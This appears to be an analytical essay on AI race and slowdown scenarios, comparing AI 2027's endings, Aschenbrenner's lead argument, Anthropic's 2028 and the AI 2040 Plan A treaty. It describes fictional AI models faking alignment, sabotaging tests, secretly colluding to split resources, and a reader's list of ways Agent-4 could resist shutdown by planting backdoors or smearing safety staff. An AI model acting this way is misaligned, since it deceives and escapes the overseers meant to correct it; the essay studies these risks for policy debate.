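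AI systems do all of the coding and most of the thinking in this process, which would take hundreds of top human researchers many years to do alone. The slowdown ending therefore relies on AI labor about as much as the race ending does, but people can check much more of the work. By January, OpenBrain has worked for three months to build a model that is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October and that it has good reason to trust.

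Safer-2 then helps oversee a more advanced model, Safer-3, whose thoughts are harder for people to read. OpenBrain plans to repeat this, with each model overseeing the next. This resembles the superalignment plan that failed with Agent-3, except that it starts with a model whose thoughts people can read.

China's DeepCent does nothing similar. Its staff know about Agent-4 and suspect their own model has the same problem, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They hope for an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and DeepCent picks one that everyone present thinks is likely to work, much as OpenBrain does in the race ending. OpenBrain's slowdown therefore makes its own model safer but not DeepCent's.

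### The President races anyway

In February 2028, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and the Chinese model, DeepCent-1, has a multiplier of 150. At those speeds, OpenBrain gains 50 months of ordinary progress on DeepCent every month, but DeepCent could make that much progress in about ten days.

The new chips have also given OpenBrain less of a speed advantage than one might expect. In August, OpenBrain had twice DeepCent's computing power and 2.5 times its multiplier. Now it has five times DeepCent's computing power but only 1.3 times its multiplier. Much of the extra computing power seems to be making up for the progress OpenBrain lost.

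Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the President asks it what to do. It describes three strategies:

- Hold back, and let China gain an overwhelming advantage.
- Race hard until America can crush China, at the risk of a war that could become nuclear.
- Make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to be careful.

Safer-3 isn't certain that people would keep control of its successors, and it thinks more time could reduce the risk. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race. He hopes China won't go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can make a deal before the war goes nuclear.

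By this point the redirection has worked. OpenBrain has an aligned model that gives excellent advice, and America is ahead again. But the President still faces a close rival, and the choice is his because the AI system follows orders. Solving alignment can remove the danger that the AI system will turn on its developers, but the incentive to race and the danger of war remain.

By April, OpenBrain has built Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Tests suggest it is aligned, but AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

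A committee member would find this uncomfortably similar to the race ending, in which Agent-5 also supplies convincing evidence that it is safe. The evidence deserves more trust this time because people could read Safer-2's thoughts before it helped check later models. But a mistake at any later step could still be fatal, and the alignment team knows it might not find out until it was too late.

### The settlement with China

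The United States and China discuss a mutual slowdown in December 2027, while OpenBrain and DeepCent are level. China wants one enough to consider war. Both countries have been working on ways to check compliance, but neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the checks would work. No mutual slowdown follows, even when the vote inside OpenBrain is to slow down.

American and Chinese negotiators meet again in June 2028, with AI systems steering both sides. Safer-4 strongly suspects that the newer Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. China does agree to run a set of tests designed by Safer-4, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running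 security in China's datacenters.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China at all. The two systems agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 will get the rest, and DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do almost anything it wants on Earth. To enforce the deal, they will design a new AI system, again called Consensus-1, along with chips that can run nothing else. They also draft a public peace treaty that the same system will enforce. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the peace treaty.

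Both countries sign the treaty and start replacing their chips. Once most of the chips in both countries run the new system, either government would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other, so the countries don't have to find every hidden chip.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup in 2030, which the AI systems have planned for years. The race ending has the same type of treaty and a successor with the same name, but both negotiating systems are misaligned, and humans get nothing. People do well in the slowdown ending because one of the two negotiators is aligned with them. Even then, a misaligned AI system gets part of space, and the Chinese government loses power because it trusted a model that it had no good way to check.

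It is also unclear who governs the winning side. The committee controls the AI systems, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it could plausibly either give up this power or keep it indefinitely.

### How much of the difference comes from the vote?

The vote directly causes some of the differences between the endings. OpenBrain wouldn't have locked the shared memory, brought in outside researchers or built a weaker model if it had decided to continue at full speed.

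Other differences between the endings come from assumptions about the world rather than from the vote. The slowdown ending assumes that reasoning in English can be made faithful enough to reveal a plot, and that someone can find a working training method within about three months. If either assumption failed, OpenBrain could lose its lead and still have a misaligned model.

Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, although the committee can't know this when it votes. The two endings make a strong case for slowing down if the model is misaligned, but they don't show how likely misalignment is.

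In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that only the race ending is realistic. He accepts that Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't mean the slowdown to be realistic, but he guesses that it is even less realistic than they think. He calls it an "exercise in hope", which he thinks is good to write as long as readers know what it is.

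To see roughly how much luck the slowdown ending needs, suppose that five things must go right: the team catches Agent-4, the readable model works, the rival companies cooperate, the new training method succeeds, and no war breaks out. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. These numbers are made up and could be too pessimistic, since a real developer might recover from one failure in a way the story doesn't describe. The race ending is also unlikely to happen exactly as written, as any detailed story is, but there are probably more ways to lose control of a misaligned superintelligence than to keep it.

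Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept much of this criticism. They write in *AI 2027* that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It is their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through" with luck, hard work and virtuous people winning power struggles. They don't endorse many of the actions in either ending.

AI 2027 includes the slowdown ending partly to get more optimistic people to describe what success would look like. It says OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like that ending. It also says that, judging from private conversations, most people at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all. If that is right, the slowdown ending, though lucky, is still more cautious than what most of those people expected in 2025.

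### Would Agent-4 let OpenBrain replace it?

The slowdown also depends on Agent-4 doing very little to save itself. This is hard to believe, since Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and has every reason to expect trouble after the memo leaks. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader suggested several things that it could do before the vote:

- Plant a backdoor in the company's network, so that it could escape even after a shutdown.
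- Let a competitor steal the model, then blame the theft on the difficulty of cyberdefense.
- Reveal wrongdoing by committee members and employees who favor safety, or give better advice to the people who want to race.

Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received. He had considered it before publication but kept the story as it was. One of his reasons was that Agent-4 might be very good at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get the vote it wanted. If it were good enough, he said, the result would be something like the race ending, so the objection may just make the slowdown less likely. He also thought it would be extremely risky for Agent-4 to try to escape or hack the datacenters while people were already collecting evidence.

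Kokotajlo also hoped that the committee would decide, out of Agent-4's sight, to lock the shared memory and would do it before Agent-4 could react. The reader replied that this would take planning, coding and testing, and asked how anyone could hide all that from the system in charge of cybersecurity. Kokotajlo answered that none of these strategies had come up in the team's war games, but said the players may have lacked imagination. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but doubted that they were all low-risk.

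His point about risk is reasonable before the vote. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the job of designing Agent-5, as long as it seems aligned. Waiting is a good strategy in that position. The explanation is much weaker after the committee votes to slow down, because Agent-4 can no longer count on designing its successor and every week of investigation makes OpenBrain more likely to shut it down. Although individual copies don't mind being shut down, the copies as a group try to preserve themselves.

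Locking the memory immediately is probably the most important step in the slowdown, because it makes acting as a group much harder for the copies. If Agent-4 learned of the plan even a day early, it would have about two months' worth of thinking time to respond.

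## Would a larger national lead be spent on alignment?

In *AI 2027*, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 rely heavily on the argument that DeepCent is only two months behind. If it were two years behind, OpenBrain could suspend Agent-4 for months and still be well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes roughly this case in *Situational Awareness*. He wants the United States to build a long lead early so that it has time to be careful later. But somebody would still have to decide to slow down, and Aschenbrenner writes much more about gaining the lead than about how to use it.

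### The argument in six steps

Aschenbrenner spreads the argument over several chapters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. By the end of 2027, AI systems could match or beat the best human AI researchers, and there could be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million of them.
2. These automated researchers cause an intelligence explosion, making about ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less.
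3. Current alignment methods stop working during the explosion, because people can no longer judge what the systems produce. Automated researchers must therefore do most of the alignment work too.
4. Doing this well takes time and computing power. It might mean a six-month delay in the middle of the explosion, or giving a large fraction of computing power to alignment.
5. Only a lead can supply the time. A country in a close race wouldn't dare to stop, and Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be very unstable because cheating would be so tempting.
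6. Only a government project can protect the lead from theft, stop American companies from racing each other, and make the hard decisions about when to go slower.

The figure of 100 million comes from a rough calculation in Situational Awareness of how many tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models write in) the chips could produce. Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of chips, which at 2024 prices would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He then sets half the chips aside for experiments.

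He doesn't expect a million times more research effort to make research a million times faster, since the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than humans would. He considers this limit the most important bottleneck, but he finds it hard to believe that they couldn't use the chips at least ten times better. That would be a progress multiplier of 10, the level OpenBrain reaches in June 2027 in AI 2027. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency usually improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Ten years at that pace would make algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient.

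The alignment problem follows from how developers train models now. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they like. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater wouldn't know whether the code contained a hidden backdoor. He hopes that better methods, many of which use AI to help people check other AI systems, will work for the first somewhat-superhuman models.

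His precautions would all slow capability work, even if nobody announced a pause. Monitoring might take as much computing power as the models being monitored, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's example for OpenBrain uses 1%. He would also avoid some risky training methods for as long as possible, such as rewarding a model only for its results on long tasks.

The last step combines two claims that need different evidence. Protecting a lead is mostly a security problem, and governments have relevant experience. Whether the lead would be used for alignment depends on what the people in charge would want, and Aschenbrenner offers much less evidence about that.

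### How far would two years go?

Aschenbrenner calls a two-year lead "healthy". In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he says a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin for safety and a lead of one to two months would give none.

A simple model makes these figures easier to compare. In it, the explosion takes exactly a year without interruptions. The rival starts its own explosion after a delay equal to the American lead, never pauses and steals nothing.

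| American lead | America never pauses | America pauses for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | America finishes 12 months before the rival starts | America finishes 6 months before the rival starts |
| 12 months | America finishes as the rival starts | America finishes when the rival is halfway through |
| 2 months | America finishes 2 months before the rival does | The rival finishes 4 months before America does |

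With a two-year lead, the high end of the range Aschenbrenner calls "reasonable", America could pause for almost a year and still finish its intelligence explosion before the rival's began. With a one-year lead, the low end, any pause would mean that both countries were going through an explosion at once, which he considers extremely dangerous.

The assumption about theft probably matters most. A finished AI model is a large file, and Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China steals an automated researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion immediately, erasing an American lead of two months or two years alike. A six-month pause would make this somewhat more likely, because spies would have six more months to try to copy the model.

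Aschenbrenner would therefore accept slower research in return for better security. He discusses measures that slow research by 10%, which over two years would delay progress by about two and a half months. He thinks this is clearly worth it for the country, since keeping 90% of the pace is better than having China steal everything. A single company might disagree, because it would fall behind American competitors that skipped the measures.

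If one company spends six months on alignment, its American competitors can use that time to pass it. Aschenbrenner says Western companies would need to coordinate to "spend some of our lead", and a merged national project would solve that problem.

### What sets the project off, and who runs it?

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027. He describes several things that could set off a government project:

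- Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that human-level AI is close.
- AI systems give frightening demonstrations, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on their own.
- Americans discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies.

He thinks the project will be underway by 2027 or 2028, possibly as early as late 2026. He expects the intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. The abstract for his September 2024 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gave the same date for the project.

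None of these triggers is evidence that a model is misaligned. In AI 2027, the government tightens its control over OpenBrain after a leaked memo about misalignment, though officials also have other worries. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the government steps in because it sees AI as powerful and China as dangerous. Officials who join for those reasons would probably see a slowdown as a threat to the project's main purpose.

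He also expects the government to be late and clumsy. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to shows and, within a few weeks, the whole country had shut down. The Manhattan Project started slowly too. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the full effort began only in December 1941, and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that officials had delayed it by at least a year. A year's delay this time would use up half of a two-year lead if China spent that year stealing the companies' research. The companies would keep working in the meantime, so a late start would matter less if their secrets were already safe.

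The project could stop short of full nationalization. Aschenbrenner expects it to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that supply their chips. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, unlike the trailing companies in AI 2027, which the President shuts down. Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

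He is vaguer about who would be in command. He wants a "sane chain of command" under an elected government, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, partly because even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He doesn't say which official would approve a training run or who could overrule that official, and at the end of the chapter he describes the head of the project only as "whoever they put in charge".

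### Who would decide to slow down?

Aschenbrenner describes a moment of choice quite similar to the one OpenBrain faces in September. The alignment measurements look ambiguous, and some warning signs suggest that the next generation of superintelligence might go wrong. Someone suggests delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and started its own intelligence explosion. The passage ends with the question "what should we do?", which he doesn't answer.

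He adds that such decisions will require competence and seriousness. They will, but a serious official could reasonably decide either way. The argument for a lead is that the American project would use it to slow down at this point, so it matters a lot that the scenario stops before anyone decides.

He does propose that developers should have "extremely high confidence" in their alignment methods before each tenfold increase in capability. They should also set limits in advance, such as requiring that a model's reasoning stay readable, and drop them only if absolutely necessary. He thinks approving the next generation of superintelligence should eventually be as serious a decision as launching a military operation. But in a race, developers can come to see dropping almost any limit as necessary.

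Aschenbrenner's project would therefore have the time, chips and authority to use a lead for alignment, but almost no mechanism for doing so. He proposes no rule that would stop a training run when the evidence is bad, reserves no share of computing power for alignment, and does not say how large America's lead should be before it starts using it. He acknowledges much of this. He calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question, and says that hardly anyone has worked on how to organize the project or what its checks and balances should be.

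*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is an attempt to fill this gap. It proposes clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and would let either leadership or technical staff start an emergency pause. Staff would have protected ways to report concerns, and some reports would be compulsory, such as when a concerning capability appears or the project reaches a new level of computing power. The project would also continually assess whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it wasn't.

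These rules could have made a large difference at OpenBrain, where the safety team could only write memos and make requests. With the power to start an emergency pause, the team could have suspended Agent-4 in September, before any newspaper got involved. But the rules' effect would depend heavily on their thresholds. A rule that halts development only after proof of misalignment wouldn't have stopped Agent-4, because OpenBrain had no proof until it slowed down. If ambiguous evidence were enough to trigger a halt, halts would probably be frequent, and leaders in a hurry might weaken the rule.

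Alignment would also compete with other uses of the lead. Aschenbrenner wants the project to develop defenses against new weapons and to remake the American military. Once it is clear that America will decisively win, he would offer China a deal in which America shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Spending the lead on alignment would make this deal harder to reach, because each month of slower progress makes it less clear that America will win. An official who wanted the deal could argue for finishing the race first and being careful afterwards, though the dangerous part might already be over by then.

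### What is the lead for in Anthropic's scenarios?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a related argument, *2028*, in May 2026. *2028* describes two ways the competition with China could look in that year. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. In the other, they are only a few months ahead.

The difference comes mainly from computing power. In the preferred scenario, the United States has stopped the smuggling of advanced chips into China and blocked Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign datacenters. It has also hindered distillation, which here means secretly collecting an American model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic cites one analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It cites another estimate that stronger controls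 would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic prefers a lead about as long as Aschenbrenner's, but for somewhat different reasons. It would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules and norms for advanced AI, and more influence over China, including on AI safety. It would also help American security and make American AI more attractive to other countries.

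Anthropic does make one argument that is close to Aschenbrenner's. It says that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before taking sensible safety measures and would make governments reluctant to regulate. A longer lead should ease that pressure. But Anthropic doesn't say that American companies should use the lead to slow down, and it doesn't propose moving computing power to alignment research. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace four months later.)

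In the preferred scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that are large advances on earlier ones, and their lead is still growing. Nothing in the scenario suggests that America is using some of this lead for alignment, though in principle it could be doing so while China falls behind even faster. The scenario also gives no date or condition for when the lead would be used this way.

Still, Anthropic's proposals are easier to combine with a slowdown than a crash program would be. Chip controls lengthen the lead by slowing China, so they don't require America to go faster. If America really had 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, it could use half for alignment and still have more than five times as much as China for everything else. This assumes someone could direct the computing power of several competing companies, which is the coordination problem Aschenbrenner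 wants the government to solve.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it asks for. Its business would probably benefit from tighter limits on the chips its Chinese competitors can use, action against companies that copy American models, and continued government support for exporting American AI. It doesn't ask for a slowdown at home, which would cost it money, at least in the short run. This doesn't make the company wrong about chips, but it is some reason to be careful with a safety argument whose recommendations all suit the company making it.

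Aschenbrenner's investment fund gives him a similar interest. Soon after he published his essays, Lawfare noted he was already raising millions of dollars for the fund, and it went on to manage over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. The fund would presumably do well if the enormous build-up of chips and power he predicts took place. But he argued for better security before he had a fund. According to the same page, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns.

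### Could announcing a race shorten the lead?

Aschenbrenner expects visible AI progress to alert the American and Chinese governments at about the same time. He thinks Americans should assume that China will make an all-out effort, though he admits that its government might turn out to be incompetent or might stifle its own companies. But a trillion-dollar American project to build a decisive weapon would very likely alert China. If China would otherwise have moved slowly, announcing the race could turn it into the competitor that the lead is supposed to guard against.

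China's behavior up to early 2026 gives this objection some support. A reader commenting on *How did Leopold do*, Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation of the essays, wrote that Chinese companies looked much more competitive than they had in 2024. But the commenter saw little or no evidence that China was trying to build human-level AI through sheer scale. Funding seemed tiny next to America's, and the Chinese government was even discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help Huawei. The commenter didn't have full funding figures, and a secret project would be hard to see from outside. Still, China's visible activity doesn't look much like the all-out effort Aschenbrenner told Americans to plan for.

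The lead is also much shorter than Aschenbrenner wanted, even without such an effort. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's, though it called such estimates uncertain. If "several months" means about six, the six-month delay he considers would use up the entire lead. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, foreign datacenters and distillation for much of China's progress, so better enforcement might lengthen the lead again.

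Aschenbrenner would mainly reply that China will eventually understand the stakes whatever America says, and that it would be reckless to count on Chinese inaction. He also wants to give other countries less reason to race. He would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with those that agree not to build their own and accept safety rules, much as the United States once offered help with civilian nuclear power. Both points are reasonable, but they support better security and early diplomacy at least as much as they support a declared race, because a company can protect its models without announcing that it seeks a permanent military advantage.

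He could also reply that he is predicting a race rather than calling for one, since he describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls the project the only sane option, which makes this reply hard to accept. The New Atlantis reads him as both calling for and expecting a new Manhattan Project. If officials follow his advice because he says the project is inevitable, his prediction will have helped cause it.

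A long lead could also be dangerous because it gives rivals a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner thinks that countries will have strong incentives to disable a rival's datacenters before it pulls irreversibly ahead, and he worries about last-ditch Chinese sabotage. A pause shortly before superintelligence would lengthen the period in which China has both the motive and the opportunity to attack. This could make a pause much more harmful than the lost months of lead alone would, but it doesn't show that pausing is a mistake, since a misaligned superintelligence could be worse than an attack.

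The lead might also be impossible to get. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Rob Bensinger points out that superintelligence might take much less computing power to train than Aschenbrenner expects. The government could then do everything Aschenbrenner asks and still fail to keep the technology to itself for long enough. Chip controls would help less if a rival needed only a few chips.

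### Would a project built to win slow down?

Aschenbrenner lists the duties of the project's head in one long sentence. The first is "to build AGI, and to build it fast". Preventing a rogue superintelligence comes after putting the economy on a wartime footing and fighting off Chinese attacks. Many people would ask the project's head for more speed, and perhaps a few would ask for three months of alignment research.

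It isn't clear that a larger lead would make America more likely to slow down for alignment work. People can argue that a small lead makes stopping too risky, but they can also argue that America shouldn't stop when it is far ahead and winning. OpenBrain's leaders make the second argument when China offers a treaty in the race ending of AI 2027. Someone who believes that superintelligence brings permanent military dominance may never think the lead is large enough to give up any of it for alignment.

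The history of nuclear weapons isn't encouraging either. Aschenbrenner begins his chapter on the intelligence explosion with the hydrogen bomb, which arrived seven years after the Hiroshima bomb and was about a thousand times as powerful. He adds in a note that governments replaced their old bombs with the new ones without adjusting their war plans for the increase in power. America had won the race for the atomic bomb and still went on to build the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949 and America was by then in another race.

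Bensinger doubts that any government could carry out the plan well enough. He compares it to hoping for an excellent bureaucracy that can quickly open "a thirty-digit combination lock", when opening it requires inventing several new fields and solving problems that nobody understands well. He says his own proposal doesn't need that sort of success. His objection would apply even if everyone in the project sincerely wanted to spend the lead on alignment, because they would still have to know when to stop and what to do with the time.

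Aschenbrenner mainly replies that leaving AI to private companies would be worse. AI companies are startups with commercial incentives, and in 2024 he wrote that none of them had shown much willingness to make costly trade-offs for safety. He adds that their special governance arrangements collapsed when first tested. By contrast, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's military power in check.

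That impressive record is mostly one of restraint in using weapons, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a government would slow the development of a weapon while a rival is working on the same thing. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and he "strongly advocated against" an AI pause, so he would presumably want the project to slow down only when the danger was fairly specific.

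Aschenbrenner has a stronger point about competition between American companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's main American competitors are far enough behind that it worries mostly about China. If several companies were level, any one that stopped to investigate its model would fall behind within weeks. Merging them into one project would remove that pressure, and the project's leaders could move half of their chips to alignment without losing to another American company. They would still have to want to make that move, and Aschenbrenner's plan would choose them largely for their ability to win.

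## Could a US–China agreement replace the race?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to respond to a close rival by extending its lead. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead proposes an agreement that would let the United States and China both spend years on alignment without either falling behind. Kokotajlo and his five co-authors argue that China would accept it, that cheating would be hard, and that ten extra years would probably be enough.

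### What the president can choose

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look fairly ordinary. AI systems disrupt some professions and earn their developers far more money, but people still manage the systems, and no company has fully automated coding. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which does little to slow the race. By 2028, the world's biggest companies are AI companies, and they may spend more on datacenters than the United States spends on its military.

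AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, which leads to the decision that a leaked memo forces in AI 2027. Several "Mythos moments" also convince the government that it is losing control of the situation. Alexander uses this term in Astral Codex Ten, after an Anthropic model that broke out of a test environment when researchers told it to try. The candidates argue about what to do, and the unnamed winner carries out the plan he or she campaigned on.

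The president has five main options, listed here from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | What the United States does | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
| D, "do nothing" | Automates AI research as fast as possible | Tries to win the race |
| C, "burn the lead" | Slows down by a few months for safety | Stays just ahead |
| B, "fight China" | Slows down somewhat more | Holds China back with strict export controls, cyberattacks or even military strikes |
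| A | Delays superintelligence by about ten years | Makes a deal that each side can verify |
| S, "shut it all down" | Stops creating new AI systems | Makes a deal to stop |

(Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already used similar letters for a related set of plans.)

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. A president who insists on staying ahead therefore has only a few months to spend under Plan C. Plan B might provide more time, but it could start a war.

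Kokotajlo acknowledges that the list omits some options, such as slowing down alone and hoping that China follows. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the list also omits a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argues that a takeover is the simplest promise a candidate could make if voters are angry at the companies, and doubts that any government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The objection is reasonable, especially since the government takes partial control of OpenBrain in AI 2027. A takeover might make a deal easier to enforce, but it would also put all of America's strongest AI under one person, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors badly want to avoid.

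In the short scenarios for plans B, C and D, the United States also negotiates with China. The talks fail, as they do in AI 2027, but here because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. A president who wants Plan A would therefore have to accept Chinese inspectors in American datacenters, which may be harder to justify at home than the slowdown itself.

### Would both countries want a deal?

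China has some reason to accept an agreement because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better for it than an American victory. But Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese leaders probably don't see it this way yet. He thinks they don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and expect to win in the long run. They would probably refuse a deal unless one of those beliefs changed, for example if they realized that America's chip advantage would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives.

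Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. He offers Americans who aren't worried about misalignment two reasons to want one. A president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence could become a dictator, and other nuclear powers might go to war to prevent one country from getting so far ahead.

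He concedes that these reasons are weakest for the president and the chief executives, who might hope to end up with the power themselves. This is a problem because a deal needs the president's agreement and would be much easier with the companies' help.

If a country wants to race when it thinks it is ahead and make a deal when it thinks it is behind, two countries that agree about who is ahead will rarely want a deal at the same time. Fear of war and fear of misaligned AI are a better basis for an agreement because both countries can have these fears at once.

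### How the agreement works

The scenario starts with a crude deal and improves it later. *Executive summary*, a summary of the scenario on Substack, describes the opening steps, and Alexander explains how the countries would track the chips. Put together, the process is roughly this:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. Existing models keep serving customers.
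2. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips using the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.
3. They move the chips into licensed datacenters, where each side can send auditors.
4. After long negotiations, companies start training new models again, but they have to publish their research.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the last condition "total research transparency". Datacenters that train models must publish logs of their activity, including the designs and alignment techniques they use. Auditors from America, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore check that the logs are complete. Datacenters that only serve customers can keep conversations private. Slow connections between their chips would make it very inefficient to train a model there secretly.

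Publishing the research should make alignment easier, because any scientist could study how a company trained its model and argue about what went wrong. It would also make it harder for a company to give its model secret loyalties. And it would help other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears a monopoly on advanced AI. The United States would be giving up much of its lead on purpose.

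The agreement bans rapid intelligence explosions. Both countries also cap how capable new models can be, and they raise the cap together. Kokotajlo wants progress to continue at about the pace of the last couple of decades.

Under the agreement, each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator. One of the authors replied in the discussion *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* that beyond transparency and a way to destroy chips, countries would have to "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis". That leaves open the hardest question, which is who decides when it is safe to raise the ceiling. If Chinese experts think a model is safe and American experts don't, the agreement has no obvious way to settle the dispute. The policy researcher Séb Krier makes the opposite complaint, that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our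 response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this.

### Can the two sides check on each other?

Some of the devices that inspectors would need don't exist yet, and Alexander thinks they would take one to two years to develop. They should be fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later hardware would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% as much as each new datacenter.

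Time is a bigger problem than money. The countries make their deal in 2029, and without it they would have superintelligence in 2030. If nobody has built the devices by then, the first halt might have to rely on much cruder checks for a year or two. This is a good reason to build the devices now, even for someone who thinks a deal is unlikely, because a president can't make up the lost time later.

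Chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides want. If smugglers have brought thousands of advanced chips into China, even the Chinese government may not know where they are, so it can't prove to American officials that it has no secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing America's export controls properly or repealing them. Anthropic wants to strengthen the controls, which could help if it stopped the smuggling, but weak controls might leave America with a small lead and a rival that can't account for its chips.

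Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and they assume a government might use the rest for a covert project. They calculate such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb gives a rough check on this estimate. He guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster. If $C$ is the amount of computing power, that means

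$$\text{research speed} \propto C^{0.48}.$$

In early 2029 in the scenario, the world has computing power equivalent to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips, and about half of it is used for AI research. One version of the covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, or 1/200 of the computing power used for research. By this rule, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take the project about 12 years.

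This agrees well with the scenario's estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise take three months, the covert project would need only about three years. The calculation also compares the project with all of the world's research chips. If a single company needed only a quarter of those chips for its explosion, the covert project would be only about six times slower.

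Published research makes the problem worse, because a covert project can read it too. To limit this, companies in Plan A make their models more capable mostly by using more chips, which a covert project can't easily get, rather than better algorithms. One commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* worries that people could use published techniques to make existing open models dangerous, and another notes that nobody can take back research once it is public. A small project might also find a new method that needs few chips. A reply in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* says that such breakthroughs are rare. That is true so far, but it is less reassuring when millions of AIs are looking for them.

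### What if the deal collapses?

The world keeps building chips while the deal lasts, so if the deal collapses, both countries can race with far more computing power than they had in 2029. Lawfare host Kevin Frazier told Kokotajlo that Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, calls these chips "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo accepts that this is a serious problem. By his rule of thumb, 100 times as many chips would make research about nine times faster, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about six weeks. Global computing power for AI doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI research that 80,000 Hours lists, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in less than four years. A deal that lasted four years and then failed might leave people with much less time to react than if there had been no deal.

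Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Both countries can use kill switches to destroy the datacenters built since the deal, so if the deal collapsed, everyone would return to roughly the computing power of 2029. As a backup in case someone sabotages the switches, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build its new datacenters in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal fell apart, each country could easily seize the other's datacenters, so the owners would probably destroy their chips first. He hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on datacenters inside either country.

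(A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, also relies on rivals being able to disable each other's AI projects. One of the people behind it complained in the comments on Plan A that the scenario doesn't cite it.)

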